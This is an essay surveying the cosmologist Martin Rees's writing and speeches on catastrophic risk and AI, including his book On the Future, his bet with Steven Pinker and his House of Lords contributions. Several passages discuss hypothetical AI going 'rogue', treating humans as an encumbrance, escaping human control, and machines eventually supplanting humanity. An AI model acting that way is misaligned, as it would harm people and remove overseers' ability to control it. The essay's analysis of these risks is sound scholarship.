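# Martin Rees on artificial intelligence: "On the Future" (2018) and his later public statements

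## Who Martin Rees is and how he came to write about catastrophe

Martin Rees (born 1942) is a British cosmologist who has warned for more than twenty years that new technology makes this century unusually dangerous. At Cambridge he worked on black holes, quasars and the first stars. He was Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025 and President of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, from 2005 to 2010. Since 2005 he has sat as a crossbencher, a member with no party, in the House of Lords, where he speaks on AI among other subjects. He set out his views on AI in *On the Future* (2018), a short book for general readers. He worries most about misuse (people deliberately using technology to do harm), social disruption, and the failure of networks that everyone depends on. He worries less about takeover, the scenario in which AI systems escape human control and gain decisive power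 over people. Takeover scenarios usually involve superintelligence, a machine far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

In *Curtains For Us All?* (2017), a talk for the online magazine Edge, Rees called himself "a follower" on AI and "in no sense an expert". He came to write about catastrophe through talks on other subjects. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision, he explained that he had spent years speaking to students and other groups about arms control, the environment and the responsibilities of scientists, and had turned his notes into a book. That book was *Our Final Century* (2003), which his American publisher sold as *Our Final Hour*.

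In 2012 Rees helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge to address the same worries. His co-founders, io9 reported at the time, were the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. In *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, David Hulme asked Rees why the centre was founded only then, when volcanoes and earthquakes had always been with us. Rees answered that the main threats now come from human action, and that a disaster in one region no longer stays there. In the Edge talk he added that huge numbers of people study carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation, but few study disasters that are improbable but enormous. He said the centre would more than justify its existence if it cut the risk of one catastrophe by one part in a thousand.

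### The fifty-fifty estimate

The thesis of *Our Final Century* is that "humanity is more at risk than at any earlier phase in its history", a line the diplomat Crispin Tickell quoted in his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (2003). Part of the danger is the pressure a growing population puts on the climate and the living world. But the part Rees later called the most distinctive concerns small groups. He likes to say that the global village will have its village idiots, and that they will have global range. Technology gives individuals more power to do damage, and a connected world spreads that damage further.

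In an article for Times Higher Education just before the book appeared, Rees imagined a world with millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine, where one person's error could kill everyone. He argued that such a world would probably never arrive because it would be too unstable, like a very high house of cards. Long before anyone could end the species, millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day. Everyone would know that more attacks were coming and that nobody could prevent them, and society might decay and regress under the strain. The argument leads to breakdown rather than extinction, which helps explain what he meant by his famous number.

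Rees's exact wording supports the same reading. He put the odds at "no better than 50-50 that our present civilisation on earth will survive" until 2100. Tickell quotes the sentence, and so does a columnist in the South China Morning Post's *Scientists*, with one trivial difference. The column also quotes Rees's warning that malign intent or misadventure could foreclose life's "human and post-human future". So Rees did have extinction in view, but his 50-50 estimate was for the survival of present civilisation.

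Publishers and journalists often misreported Rees's even odds for civilisation as odds for human survival. The edition Tickell reviewed had the subtitle "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", and the publisher's blurb for *Our Final Hour* (2003) gave "humanity" the same even chance. The Economist reported the figure as the risk of human extinction by 2100, and CSER, the centre Rees co-founded, reposted the passage on its website as *Will humans wipe out humanity?* (2019). Sean Illing of Vox correctly reported even odds for civilisation in an introduction that CSER also carries, *Vox interviews Martin Rees* (2018).

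Rees himself corrected the extinction reading soon after the book came out. When Vision asked whether he was predicting the end of the world, he said no, but he saw a 50 percent chance that civilisation would suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. When the interviewer came back to "odds of survival", Rees replied, "I mean odds of survival of civilization." He thought it unlikely that everyone would die. In 2017 he told Hulme that nobody can really calculate such a thing, but that he would put the risk of "a very severe setback to our civilization" this century at 50 percent or more.

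That settles whether Rees means the species or civilisation, but not how bad the event has to be. For what seems to be the same estimate, he has described both a civilisation that fails to survive and one that takes a terrible blow and rebuilds.

Here, a setback to civilisation means a catastrophe that does great damage but leaves survivors who could recover. It differs from an existential catastrophe in whether recovery is possible, not in the death toll. Rees drew this distinction in his preface to the 2021 paperback of *On the Future* (p. xii), where he wrote that a societal or ecological collapse could be temporary, or could spread so far that the survivors never rebuilt a civilisation at the present level. The second outcome is existential even though people live through it. His fifty-fifty odds cover both, and he has never said how he would divide them. People who agree on the facts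 about AI may still rank its risks differently because of this distinction. Someone who cares mainly about permanent loss may rank takeover first even at low odds, while someone who cares about the next bad decade will focus on misuse and failing networks.

### The bet with Steven Pinker

Nobody can check the fifty-fifty estimate before 2100, but at about the same time Rees made another forecast that could be checked sooner. On Long Bets, a website where people back public predictions with money for charity, he predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event. The casualties had to occur within a six-month period that began before the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as a terror attack.

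The forecast's small print, reproduced by the musician Bob Ostertag in *All We Have Is Each Other*, defines casualties as ideally including people who needed hospital treatment but excluding indirect deaths. When Rees retold the forecast in *On the Future*, he described it as a million deaths, a harder threshold to reach, and said he had rated the chance at 50 percent.

Steven Pinker, the Harvard cognitive scientist who has written two books on the long decline of violence, disease and poverty, took the other side of the bet in 2017. Rees gives the stake as $200 in the book, while *Wagering on catastrophe* (2021), which he and Pinker wrote for the New Statesman, gives it as $400. The larger figure is probably the two sides' stakes combined, since the site requires each side to put up the same sum, at least $200, according to the blogger Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*.

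The even-money bet favored Pinker. In 2003 Rees had put the chance of such a disaster at even over the eighteen years through 2020. If the yearly risk was constant, that works out to a little under 4 percent a year. By the middle of 2017, with no such disaster so far, the chance of one by the end of 2020 was only about one in eight. Rees thought the danger was growing, which would raise that figure somewhat.

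In the joint article, Pinker also gave general reasons for doubt. He observed that pessimists are seen as responsible and optimists as naive, which skews the odds people quote, and that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened probably won't. He added that few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. Rees accepted much of this but answered that, as in finance, one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains, so a good record is weaker evidence than it seems.

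The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, wrote in *Wuhan wager* (2024) that Covid-19 was exactly what Rees had predicted. The death toll was high enough. By Ridley's count, the virus had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so he won if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker won if it jumped from an animal.

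In the first week of 2021, when most experts favoured an animal origin for Covid-19, Rees and Pinker agreed to wait for better evidence before settling their bet. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Ridley checked the list in December 2024 and found no agency that had said so or looked likely to. One of the eleven, Public Health England, no longer existed. Pinker explained in a letter to the Spectator, *Betting men* (2024), that he and Rees had borrowed the criterion and deadline from the forecasting site Metaculus. The deadline had not yet passed, but he wrote of "my winning the bet", and added that it "does not resolve the scientific question".

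Pinker won the bet because its rules counted official silence as a win for him. But when Ridley asked both men what they believed, Rees thought the odds had shifted towards a lab leak, and Pinker, though still uncertain, leaned the same way, saying he would "go with .6 for the lab leak".

Ridley is a committed advocate of the leak theory and argued for it in a lecture at the US National Institutes of Health, which the Washington Examiner covered in *NIH hosts lecture*. But in *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 original members of the group that advised the World Health Organization on the question write that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though they still lack data they had asked for. The dispute intensified again in July 2026, as Carlson (2026) reported in *Animal spillover?*, after the release of pandemic diaries by Anthony Fauci, the former US infectious disease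 chief.

### Was the forecast too high?

Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, held this view well before Covid. In *On the Future by Rees*, a long list of disagreements with the book, he called the 2003 estimate "crazy huge". He wrote that he and many others would gladly have bet against it if Rees had been willing to bet with people who were not celebrities, and that they were still willing to bet. He also saw little evidence that individuals or small groups do more harm to the world than they used to. Rees does not seem to have replied.

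The Brier score is the usual way to mark a probability forecast. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better. Rees's forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so even a final verdict on Covid could show only whether he did better or worse than people who gave other numbers. Hanson gave no number, but a sceptic who had said 5 percent would score 0.0025 if the virus came from an animal, far better than Rees, and about 0.90 if it came from a laboratory, far worse. Until we know the origin, the sceptic has the better expected score only if the probability of a laboratory origin is below about 28 percent. Many virologists would put it well below that, but Pinker puts it at 60 percent, and "crazy huge" is harder to defend now than it seemed in 2018.

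Hanson did better on a related point. Rees had written in the book that social order would break down in rich countries once a pandemic overwhelmed the hospitals, perhaps with fewer than 1 percent of people infected. Hanson answered that order would hold at 1 percent. Covid infected far more people than that, and by the time of the 2021 preface it had killed about 0.3 percent of the population in Britain and the United States. Life was miserable and badly disrupted, but order held. Rees gives some of the credit to the robustness of the internet, even though he expects networks to be the weak point.

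### The outlook in 2018 and the plan of the book

Rees's general outlook changed little between the two books. In *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, an email interview with Undark about *On the Future*, he called the extinction of our species "most unlikely" but expected "a bumpy ride through this century". He thought we would be lucky to avoid major setbacks that spread around the world. The idea behind this is cascading failure, in which a breakdown in one network, such as electricity, spreads to others that depend on it.

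Undark also asked whether he shared Pinker's optimism. Rees agreed that for most people there has never been a better time to be alive, thanks to technology. He disagreed with Pinker about the future, because bio and cyber technology expose society to rare disasters, and people are complacent about them because they have not happened yet. He also doubted that our institutions are morally better than earlier ones, since we could give everyone a good life and don't, while medieval people could do little about their misery. He calls himself a techno-optimist and a political pessimist.

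*On the Future* has five chapters. The first, "Deep in the Anthropocene", covers nuclear weapons, climate and energy. The second, "Humanity's Future on Earth", starts with biotechnology and then discusses AI in sections on cybertechnology and robotics (2.2), jobs (2.3), human-level intelligence (2.4) and "Truly Existential Risks?" (2.5). Human-level AI means a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Rees returns to AI in the third chapter, "Humanity in a Cosmic Perspective", in sections on a posthuman era (3.4) and alien intelligence (3.5). He uses "posthumans" to mean successors of humanity, biological or electronic, that differ greatly from us. The last two chapters are about the limits of science and its place in society. The six sections that bear on AI fill 52 of the book's 228 pages of main text, and some of those pages cover other topics.

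## What "On the Future" says about AI

In *On the Future*, Rees expects machines to surpass us in the long run and carry intelligence into the galaxy. For the coming decades, he worries much more about misuse and failing networks. Much of this appeared in his earlier essays and lectures, though he made a few significant changes to the wording.

Stanley (2019), in *The perils of not thinking ahead*, reviewed the book more as an attempt to make people think about the future than as a set of predictions. Rees is modest about forecasting. In *How soon will robots take over the world?* (2015), he called scientists "rotten forecasters", often worse than science fiction writers. In the book (p. 11), he says they are almost as bad as economists at forecasting. But he does make predictions about AI, and some of his arguments depend on them.

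### Machines whose workings nobody can follow

In section 2.2 (pp. 83–90), Rees explains machine learning by comparing it with the visual part of the brain. Successive layers of processing pick out features such as lines and sharp edges, and each layer passes its output to others. A computer learns to tell cats from dogs by working through millions of images, without anyone describing a cat to it. It learns how to translate from millions of pages of multilingual European Union documents. The basic ideas date from the 1980s, but Rees says they took off two decades later because computers, doubling in speed every two years, had become about a thousand times faster.

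Rees's main example is the board game Go. Expert players had programmed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, but AlphaGo, built by Google's London company DeepMind, learned from huge numbers of games and from playing itself. In 2016 it beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. A year later AlphaGo Zero started from the rules alone and reached world class within a day. Rees calls this astonishing, but points out that AlphaGo's hardware used hundreds of kilowatts, while Lee's brain ran on about thirty watts and could do many other things (p. 88).

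AlphaGo's designers don't know how it chooses its moves. That hardly matters in a game, but Rees also imagines an algorithm that sends someone to prison, recommends surgery or sets a credit rating (p. 89). He thinks we would expect to see the reasons and to be able to contest them. He writes that we would be entitled to feel uneasy without them, even given "compelling evidence that, on average, the machines make better decisions". Someone wrongly sent to prison would still need a way to get the mistake corrected, however well the machine does on average.

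Robin Hanson, in his Overcoming Bias review, replied that you already don't know the reasons for your credit rating, and that opaque algorithms also shape many medical choices made for you. He has a fair point that opaque decisions aren't new, but this doesn't show that people are wrong to want reasons, since they may have put up with too much already. It is harder to say how much accuracy to give up for those reasons. If an opaque system wrongly jails two people in a hundred, while one that gives reasons wrongly jails four and frees one of them on appeal, the opaque system still does less harm. Rees would need to say whether he'd reject the opaque system anyway, and he doesn't.

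He is also uneasy that records of our movements, health and spending will be held in the cloud by "a multinational quasi-monopoly" (p. 90), and he thinks this is already shifting power from governments to companies. Employers can watch their workers more closely than the most controlling boss of the past could. He asks how we would feel if a stranger in a restaurant could identify us by our faces, or if fake videos became so convincing that nobody could trust visual evidence.

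### Jobs, and who pays for the carers

Rees says the prime social and economic question is whether AI will create as many jobs as it destroys, as the railways and electrification did (p. 91). He never quite answers it, but he expects machines to take over much of manufacturing and retail distribution, and many white-collar jobs, including routine legal work, accountancy, coding, medical diagnosis and even surgery. He thinks plumbers and gardeners are safer, because their work keeps changing with the physical setting. He doubts that driverless cars will cope with winding lanes and city streets full of cyclists, so drivers may keep their jobs for a long time. He also doubts that people will ever be relaxed about boarding an airliner with no pilot, even though airliners already fly mostly on autopilot.

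His remedy changed somewhat before the book. In *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, a lecture extract in Prospect, Rees (2015) cited the Financial Times columnist Martin Wolf on the need for massive redistribution to guarantee everyone a "living wage". In *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, a lecture at Bath probably given in 2017, he made the same argument as his own. He also wanted more and better public service jobs in both lectures. In the book he puts the jobs first. He finds the social disadvantages of a universal income "intimidating" and would far rather subsidise needed work that now pays too little.

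He argues for this by pointing out that the rich, who can have whatever they like, hire nannies, personal trainers and, in old age, human carers (p. 96). So human attention must be worth having, even if a robot could do the washing and feeding. He concludes that a progressive government should try to give everyone the kind of support that the best-off choose. That means many more carers, with better pay and status, paid for from the wealth that digital technology brings to a small elite and to global companies. He would also fund park gardeners, custodians and people to help those who can't manage online services, who might otherwise become a new underclass.

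Hanson calls it "crazy infeasible" to give everyone whatever the rich prefer, because there isn't enough money. He is right as a general rule, since not everyone can have a butler. The narrower plan for carers is more feasible, because automation would both free workers for those jobs and create the wealth to pay them. But a government would still have to tax that wealth, and Rees observes later in the book that companies like Google and Facebook are eroding national boundaries (p. 219).

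Poor countries could lose more. Rees warns that if robots make it cheap for rich countries to manufacture at home, Africa and the Middle East will miss the economic boost that East Asia got by undercutting Western labour costs (p. 99). He expects resentment and instability, because the poor can now see online what they are missing. Hanson sees little evidence that merely knowing about inequality leads to violent conflict.

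Rees thinks new weapons will make conflict worse if it comes. People still decide when a drone fires, but an autonomous weapon could use facial recognition to find and kill someone. In 2017 the heads of a hundred companies in the field asked the United Nations to outlaw such weapons. Rees isn't sure a treaty would work, since countries may build the weapons anyway for fear that rogue nations or extremists will (pp. 101–102).

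### Docile or "rogue"?

Section 2.4 (pp. 102–108) is about human-level AI. Rees begins by saying that machines in 2018 still lacked senses as good as ours, software to interpret what their sensors picked up, and feedback. A computer can play millions of games of Go and find out each time whether it won, but it can't watch people in their homes nearly as fast. Rees quotes Stuart Russell, an AI theorist at Berkeley, who imagined a machine scrambling eggs or chewing wires with no clear signal that it was making progress. This is a good objection to learning about people by trial and error. Large language models have since avoided much of the problem by learning from what people write, much as the translating computers Rees describes learned from EU documents.

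Rees asks whether a powerful AI would stay docile or "go rogue", whether it would understand human goals, and whether it would learn enough ethics and common sense to know when these should come first (p. 104). If it got into the internet of things, the network of connected everyday devices, it could manipulate the rest of the world. It might treat humans as an encumbrance. In the Prospect extract, Rees had credited this scenario to *Superintelligence*, a "scary and scholarly book" by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *On the Future* attributes it to "some scientists". The closest Rees comes to an answer is to say that an AI should not pursue its goal obsessively and should stop before it violates ethical norms. He admits that common sense is hard to instil and doesn't suggest how to do it.

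In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, an essay for Edge, Rees (2015) had also warned that a "hyper computer" with oracular powers might give whoever controlled it dominance of international finance and strategy. The book reduces this to an AI that could "clean up" on the stock market (p. 102). That's a pity, because the earlier version combines his two worries, a hugely capable machine and a person who misuses it.

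Rees reports a disagreement about when AI's risks need attention and doesn't take a side. Russell and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thought AI already needed guidelines for "responsible innovation". The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought such concerns too remote to bother with and worried more about real stupidity. Rees adds that AlphaGo reached its goal several years earlier than its makers expected, which left DeepMind's staff more bullish. He also foresaw trouble once AI moved out of research and became "a potentially massive money-spinner for global companies" (p. 106).

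Rees concludes that hardly anyone expects us to stay ahead of machines for ever, even at the things that set us apart. Experts argue over "the rate of travel, not the direction" (p. 108), a phrase he took almost unchanged from the Edge essay. Machines may take decades or centuries to overtake us. A superintelligent machine could design still better machines, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks this could lead to a runaway explosion of intelligence, the "singularity". Rees calls the prospect "cause for optimism", because the civilisation that supplants us might achieve things we couldn't understand. Four pages earlier he had asked whether such a machine would turn on us, and he still hasn't answered, though his optimism surely depends on the answer.

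### Which risks are truly existential

Section 2.5 (pp. 108–119), "Truly Existential Risks?", opens with failures that cascade. Rees writes that without electricity, cities would be uninhabitable and anarchic within a few days. Aircraft can spread a pandemic just as quickly, and social media can spread panic even faster. In the 2015 Prospect extract, he had called setbacks from technology or a damaged environment "strictly speaking not 'existential'" because they wouldn't wipe us all out. In the book, he allows that survivors might never rebuild.

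He then considers events that could kill everyone, and writes mostly about particle accelerators. Some physicists had wondered whether a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, crush the planet into a ball about a hundred metres across, or tear space. Rees was among those who offered reassurance. Cosmic rays collide in the galaxy at much higher energies than any accelerator can reach, and those collisions have not torn space.

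Rees suggests that the public might reasonably demand that the chance of killing everyone be below one in a billion, or even one in a trillion, before physicists ran such an experiment out of curiosity (p. 114). He puts the world's population at 7.6 billion, so even a one-in-a-billion chance works out at about eight expected deaths. He would feel uncomfortable promising a congressional committee even those odds, because nobody can put a probability on something they don't properly understand.

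Rees gives AI takeover one sentence on p. 116, where he writes that people who develop advanced AI "should avoid scenarios where a machine 'takes over'". He lists this risk with engineered pathogens and the breakdown of global infrastructure, and calls them all "near-existential". He grants that many people are inclined to dismiss such risks as science fiction, but thinks the stakes are too high to ignore them, however improbable they seem.

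It's odd that Rees spends pages on accelerators but only a sentence on AI takeover. If shaky understanding rules out confident odds in physics, it must also rule them out for a machine more intelligent than the people who built it. Rees does offer part of a reply. He warns against too much caution because of "the hidden cost of saying no" (p. 115), and the benefits of AI are far more likely than a new source of energy from a collider. So we might reasonably accept more risk from AI, though he doesn't say how much more.

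His ranking also depends on how much worse extinction is than a setback to civilisation. Rees discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which one disaster kills 90 percent of humanity and another kills everyone (pp. 116–117). The second is only slightly worse by body count, but Parfit would say it might be incomparably worse because it also prevents billions or trillions of future lives. If extinction were a thousand times as bad as the first disaster, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction would weigh as much as the certainty of the first disaster.

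Rees doesn't commit himself. He mentions philosophers who deny that possible people should count as much as actual ones, and jokes that if there are aliens, our expansion might squeeze their habitats and lower the total of "cosmic contentment". He then sets aside these "intellectual games" and says the end of the human story would sadden those of us now living. He had sounded surer in Prospect, where he wrote that avoiding complete extinction has "special resonance for an astronomer" because so much time lies ahead.

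### Electronic successors in space

Rees describes that far future in sections 3.4 and 3.5 (pp. 150–164). He expects electronic intelligence to outlast the organic kind because chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of "wet" brains, and we may already be close to the limit (p. 153). Computers have no such limit, and they improve much faster than natural selection could improve us. This is a decent argument that machines can surpass human intelligence, but it doesn't show that they will replace their owners instead of working for them.

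Rees's account of the replacement starts on Mars, where he thinks private adventurers may have bases by 2100. Their bodies won't suit the place, so they will have a strong reason to redesign themselves with genetic engineering and implants, and regulators will be too far away to stop them. In a 2018 talk with the Carnegie Council, Rees added that they might download themselves into machines. They would then need no air and might prefer weightlessness, and if they were immortal, a voyage of millions of years wouldn't deter them. He therefore expects the greatest developments to come in deep space.

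The same reasoning shapes his view of aliens. Life on a planet around a star older than the Sun could have had a head start of a billion years or more. If organic intelligence is only a brief interlude before machines take over, any signal we pick up will probably come from a machine (p. 159). He thinks inorganic intelligence may overtake humans on Earth in "only one or two more centuries". But his prediction about aliens rests partly on the assumption that life elsewhere follows the path he expects on Earth, so it can't count as evidence for that path.

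Rees also doesn't think we would understand everything such minds discovered. Computers could already search millions of possible materials for a superconductor that works at room temperature, a discovery that would earn a human scientist a Nobel prize (p. 191). The physicist David Deutsch had argued that any process is in principle computable. Rees agrees but says computing something isn't the same as understanding it. Anyone who remembers school geometry can picture a circle from *x*² + *y*² = 1. A few lines of instructions also define the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern, but nobody can picture it from the instructions alone (p. 193).

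Hanson doesn't believe the change would stay in space. People and businesses gain from being near one another, so he expects most activity to remain on Earth until the planet fills up. Posthuman abilities would also give a large competitive advantage on Earth. He suspects Rees of trying to reassure readers who have no plans to leave.

Rees's own revisions give this some support. In 2015, according to the Prospect extract, he thought it likely that machines would "gain dominance on Earth", though he already saw space as their preferred arena. In the book they "eventually gain dominance" (p. 152), but he doesn't say where, and he says he wouldn't expect or wish for such rapid changes in humanity on Earth. At the Carnegie Council, Rees said he wanted to regulate human enhancement on Earth because, if only some people could have it, the inequality would go deeper than any we have now. This is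 a good reason to want a limit, but it doesn't show that one will hold.

Rees finds it bleak to think that our successors might be zombies, machines with intelligence but no inner life. But he asks why, if they are conscious, we shouldn't look forward to their "future hegemony" (p. 153). Hanson replied that many people strongly disagree, though he might not be one of them, and that Rees should have engaged with their arguments.

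Rees should have considered that conscious machines could still treat us badly, even though their experiences would matter. He has "zero confidence" that the dominant intelligences a few centuries from now will have any emotional resonance with us (p. 7). Hanson expects a good deal of resonance, because each change will have to fit the minds and institutions that already exist. That would be a better reason to welcome the machines than the one Rees gives.

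Rees has also wavered on whether robots could be conscious. In the Edge essay, he wrote that once robots could observe and interpret the world as well as we do, we'd have no more reason to call them zombies than to call other people zombies. In the Bath lecture, he wondered whether we should feel guilty if our robots were bored. By the time he wrote "On the Future", he again treated the question as open.

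### Do the two halves fit?

They fit together well enough if human-level AI is centuries away, because the danger for now is then people and fragile networks, and the machines are a problem for our descendants. But Rees allows that humans might be surpassed in "just decades" (p. 108), and on that timetable both problems arrive this century. His strongest statement about takeover in the book comes at the end of a sentence about space, where he writes that "our survival will depend on ensuring that the AI on Earth remains 'benevolent'" (p. 153).

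Rees's best-known worry about misuse is that "Whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere." He writes this about biotechnology (p. 75), and at the Carnegie Council he applied the idea to "bio and cyber", arguing that the world has completely failed to enforce its drug and tax laws. He didn't mention AI, and he had some reason to leave it out. A dangerous virus needs only a small laboratory, while AlphaGo needed a large company and hundreds of kilowatts, which are easier to monitor. But if the maxim does hold for AI, asking developers to avoid a takeover isn't enough, because at least one of them won't comply.

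Rees doesn't think anyone can control the rate of advance (p. 218), and he doesn't want to slow progress (p. 225). He looks instead to a culture of responsible innovation and perhaps new global bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also hopes to influence the order in which inventions arrive. If a superpowerful AI went rogue, he writes, it would be too late to control anything else, whereas a highly capable AI under firm human control could help reduce the risks from biotechnology and nanotechnology (p. 218). Although Rees doesn't draw this conclusion, that is a good argument for working on the control of AI early, even for someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely and worries mainly about engineered viruses.

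## What Rees has said about AI risk and regulation since the book

On 19 November 2018, soon after the book came out, Rees spoke in a House of Lords debate on a select committee's report on AI. He said that AI was still "at the baby stage" compared with what its proponents expected (Rees, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*). He repeated the book's passage on prison sentences, surgery and credit ratings almost word for word. He also imagined a machine that knew someone well enough to write emails that seemed to come from them.

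### Attackers and carers

The speech's main addition was three near-term dangers that Rees took from *The Malicious Use of AI*, a report published that February to which his colleagues at Cambridge and Oxford had contributed. AI could make familiar kinds of cyberattack easier, so more people could carry them out. It could help with physical attacks, for instance by coordinating drones, and hackers could attack the software of driverless cars. It could also help people aim misinformation at chosen targets, block information and spy on others. Rees expected the arms race between cyber criminals and their opponents to become more expensive.

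This brings AI into his argument about village idiots with global range, which in the book was mostly about biotechnology. It also weakens Pinker's later reply that few people want senseless destruction and only a fraction of them have the skill to cause it. A tool that does some of the skilled work increases that fraction, but not the number of people with the motive.

In the speech, Rees mentioned electricity grids only as something AI could manage well. He didn't mention a takeover or failing networks.

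He spent more time on the subject of employment. He still preferred useful jobs to a universal income, and he asked the minister whether earnings from robots could pay for "Scandinavian-level welfare where the demand for carers is fully met". He hoped people would never accept machines in place of the teaching assistants who read stories to children.

Rees returned to the subject in a lecture that December, which Vodafone covered in *Positive potential of AI lies in human hands says Britain’s Astronomer Royal* (2018). He pointed out that a machine trained on human data will pick up human biases, but he thought it more serious if people couldn't get reasons for a decision and contest it. He has a point, since someone who never learns the reasons can't show that bias decided their case. But auditors can detect bias by comparing results across groups, even when nobody can explain a single decision,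 and a biased system might still give clear reasons.

On one point, Rees was more sceptical in the Lords speech than in the book. He repeated that a computer can't watch people nearly as fast as it can play games, but added that machines might never get past this barrier. If they did, he said, their speed of thought could give them advantages over us.

### What Covid added

In August 2019 Rees explained in two interviews why he expected rules on new technology to fail. Tucker (2019), in the Observer interview *Martin Rees Q&A*, asked him whether a connected world wasn't also easier to monitor. Rees answered that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can check that countries keep to nuclear rules, but that rules on cyber and biotechnology would fare more like drug and tax laws, a comparison he often makes. In the other interview, he told Robert McLachlan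 that this was because nuclear work needs large, special-purpose facilities, whereas nobody can watch every biotech lab or everyone with internet access.

Rees told McLachlan that he wanted more bodies like the IAEA and the World Health Organization for climate and energy, where they could verify the pledges countries had made in Paris. He proposed no such body for cyberattacks, which he expected AI to make worse. Instead, he hoped to reduce the number of people with "a justifiable grievance against the world", and he blamed inequality for how many there were. His plan for better jobs would also serve this aim. But he said that one person can do the damage, so some risk would remain even if far fewer people were aggrieved.

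Covid-19 then gave Rees an example of a disaster that spreads. In the 2021 preface to *On the Future*, he contrasted modern societies with medieval villages, which went on functioning after the Black Death had halved their populations (p. ix). He noted that the British government had a detailed plan for pandemic influenza but none for other diseases, and he didn't want governments to repeat the mistake by preparing only for another coronavirus. He wrote that a massive cyberattack, an engineered or escaped pathogen, a cascading failure of infrastructure and an accidental nuclear war were all becoming more likely each year (p. xi). He left AI off this list, and the preface discusses it mainly as a force in the labour market and as one of the technologies that could make the future better.

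Rees argued for preparing as a form of insurance. He cited estimates that Covid would cost more than $20 trillion over five years, and thought it prudent to spend several hundred billion dollars on reducing such risks (p. xv). Spending $500 billion would break even if it cut the chance of another loss of that size by 2.5 percentage points. That seems a good bargain for pandemics, which have happened often enough for a rough estimate of the odds. The calculation is harder for a worldwide failure of the internet, which has never happened.

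The preface also returned to the idea of global bodies, which Rees no longer confined to climate and energy. He wrote that no single nation could regulate threatening technologies, especially those developed by "globe-spanning commercial conglomerates". He asked whether nations would have to yield more sovereignty to new organisations like the WHO or the IAEA (pp. xv–xvi).

### A signature and a speech in 2023

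Rees signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, on 30 May 2023. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) printed the sentence in full. The list of signatories describes Rees as "Professor of Physics, Cambridge University". According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, it verified signatories by email or personal contact.

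Eight weeks later, on 24 July, the Lords debated advanced AI. Hansard (2023), the official record, shows Rees telling the House that headlines quoting experts on "human extinction" might be "scaremongering". He didn't mention the statement warning of extinction, though Lord Fairfax, another signatory, had read it out less than half an hour earlier. The list of signatories has no dates, so Rees may have signed after the speech.

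The two positions are compatible. The statement gives no probability, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still want governments to work to prevent it, as Rees had argued in the book. But "scaremongering" was an odd word for him to choose. In the preface he had told anyone tempted to call his own warnings scaremongering to remember how unlikely a pandemic had seemed before 2020 (p. xi), and people who fear a takeover could give him the same answer.

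In the speech he was surer about other dangers. He called the misuse or malfunction of AI "certainly a potential societal threat on the scale of a pandemic". He was less concerned about a takeover by superintelligence than about our coming to depend on networks whose failure could bring down the electricity grid, GPS or the internet and cause breakdowns around the world. In the book he had discussed cascading failures but gave AI little part in them. He still didn't spell out what AI adds to the risk, but he had begun the speech by saying that it copes better than people do with fast-changing networks such as grids. If so, engineers will hand more of the work to it, and fewer of them will know how to run a grid when the AI fails.

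Rees wanted developers to test new algorithms thoroughly before wide use, much as drug companies test medicines before governments approve them. This suits an algorithm that recommends surgery, because its makers can try it on many past cases and count the errors. It's less help with the dangers he worries about most. A trial won't show what happens when hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on the same system and it fails for all of them at once, or everything a criminal might do with it.

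He also warned that multinationals could move between countries to evade AI rules, as they do to evade fair taxation, and asked how the UK could help to set up an enforceable system "with global range". The tax comparison is only partly right, because a company can book its profits in a low-tax country and go on selling in Britain, but a government can bar companies that break its safety rules from selling in its market. In the same debate, Viscount Chandos recalled a Silicon Valley founder who had called the EU's data protection law the de facto global standard. Chandos attributed this to the size of the EU market, an advantage Britain no longer has in negotiations. A large market's rules may therefore be harder to evade than Rees suggests, but Britain would struggle to set those rules by itself.

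Rees thought ChatGPT had made legal jobs especially vulnerable, because a machine can digest all of the legal literature. He again wanted to tax the winners and reserve the money for carers. He no longer claimed that machines might never learn how people behave, and said it was still unclear whether robots would be "idiot savants" or show superhuman intelligence in all areas.

Viscount Camrose, replying for the government, answered Rees by name on two points. On the conglomerates, he said ministers had met the major developers. On jobs, he cited a World Economic Forum survey in which 25 percent of organisations expected AI to lead to job losses and 50 percent expected it to create job growth. Those are percentages of organisations, though, so a few large ones could cut more jobs than many small ones add. Camrose promised the government would monitor AI risks centrally, including existential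 ones, and host an international summit on AI safety that autumn. He didn't take up Rees's proposals for drug-style testing or for taxing the gains from AI to pay carers.

### The longer view

Rees gives machines a larger role when he talks about the far future. In September 2022 he spoke to the New Statesman about a "transition from flesh and blood towards electronic entities". The magazine's writer took him to mean that this was likely to begin this century. In *On the Future* he had allowed one or two more centuries for inorganic intelligence to overtake us.

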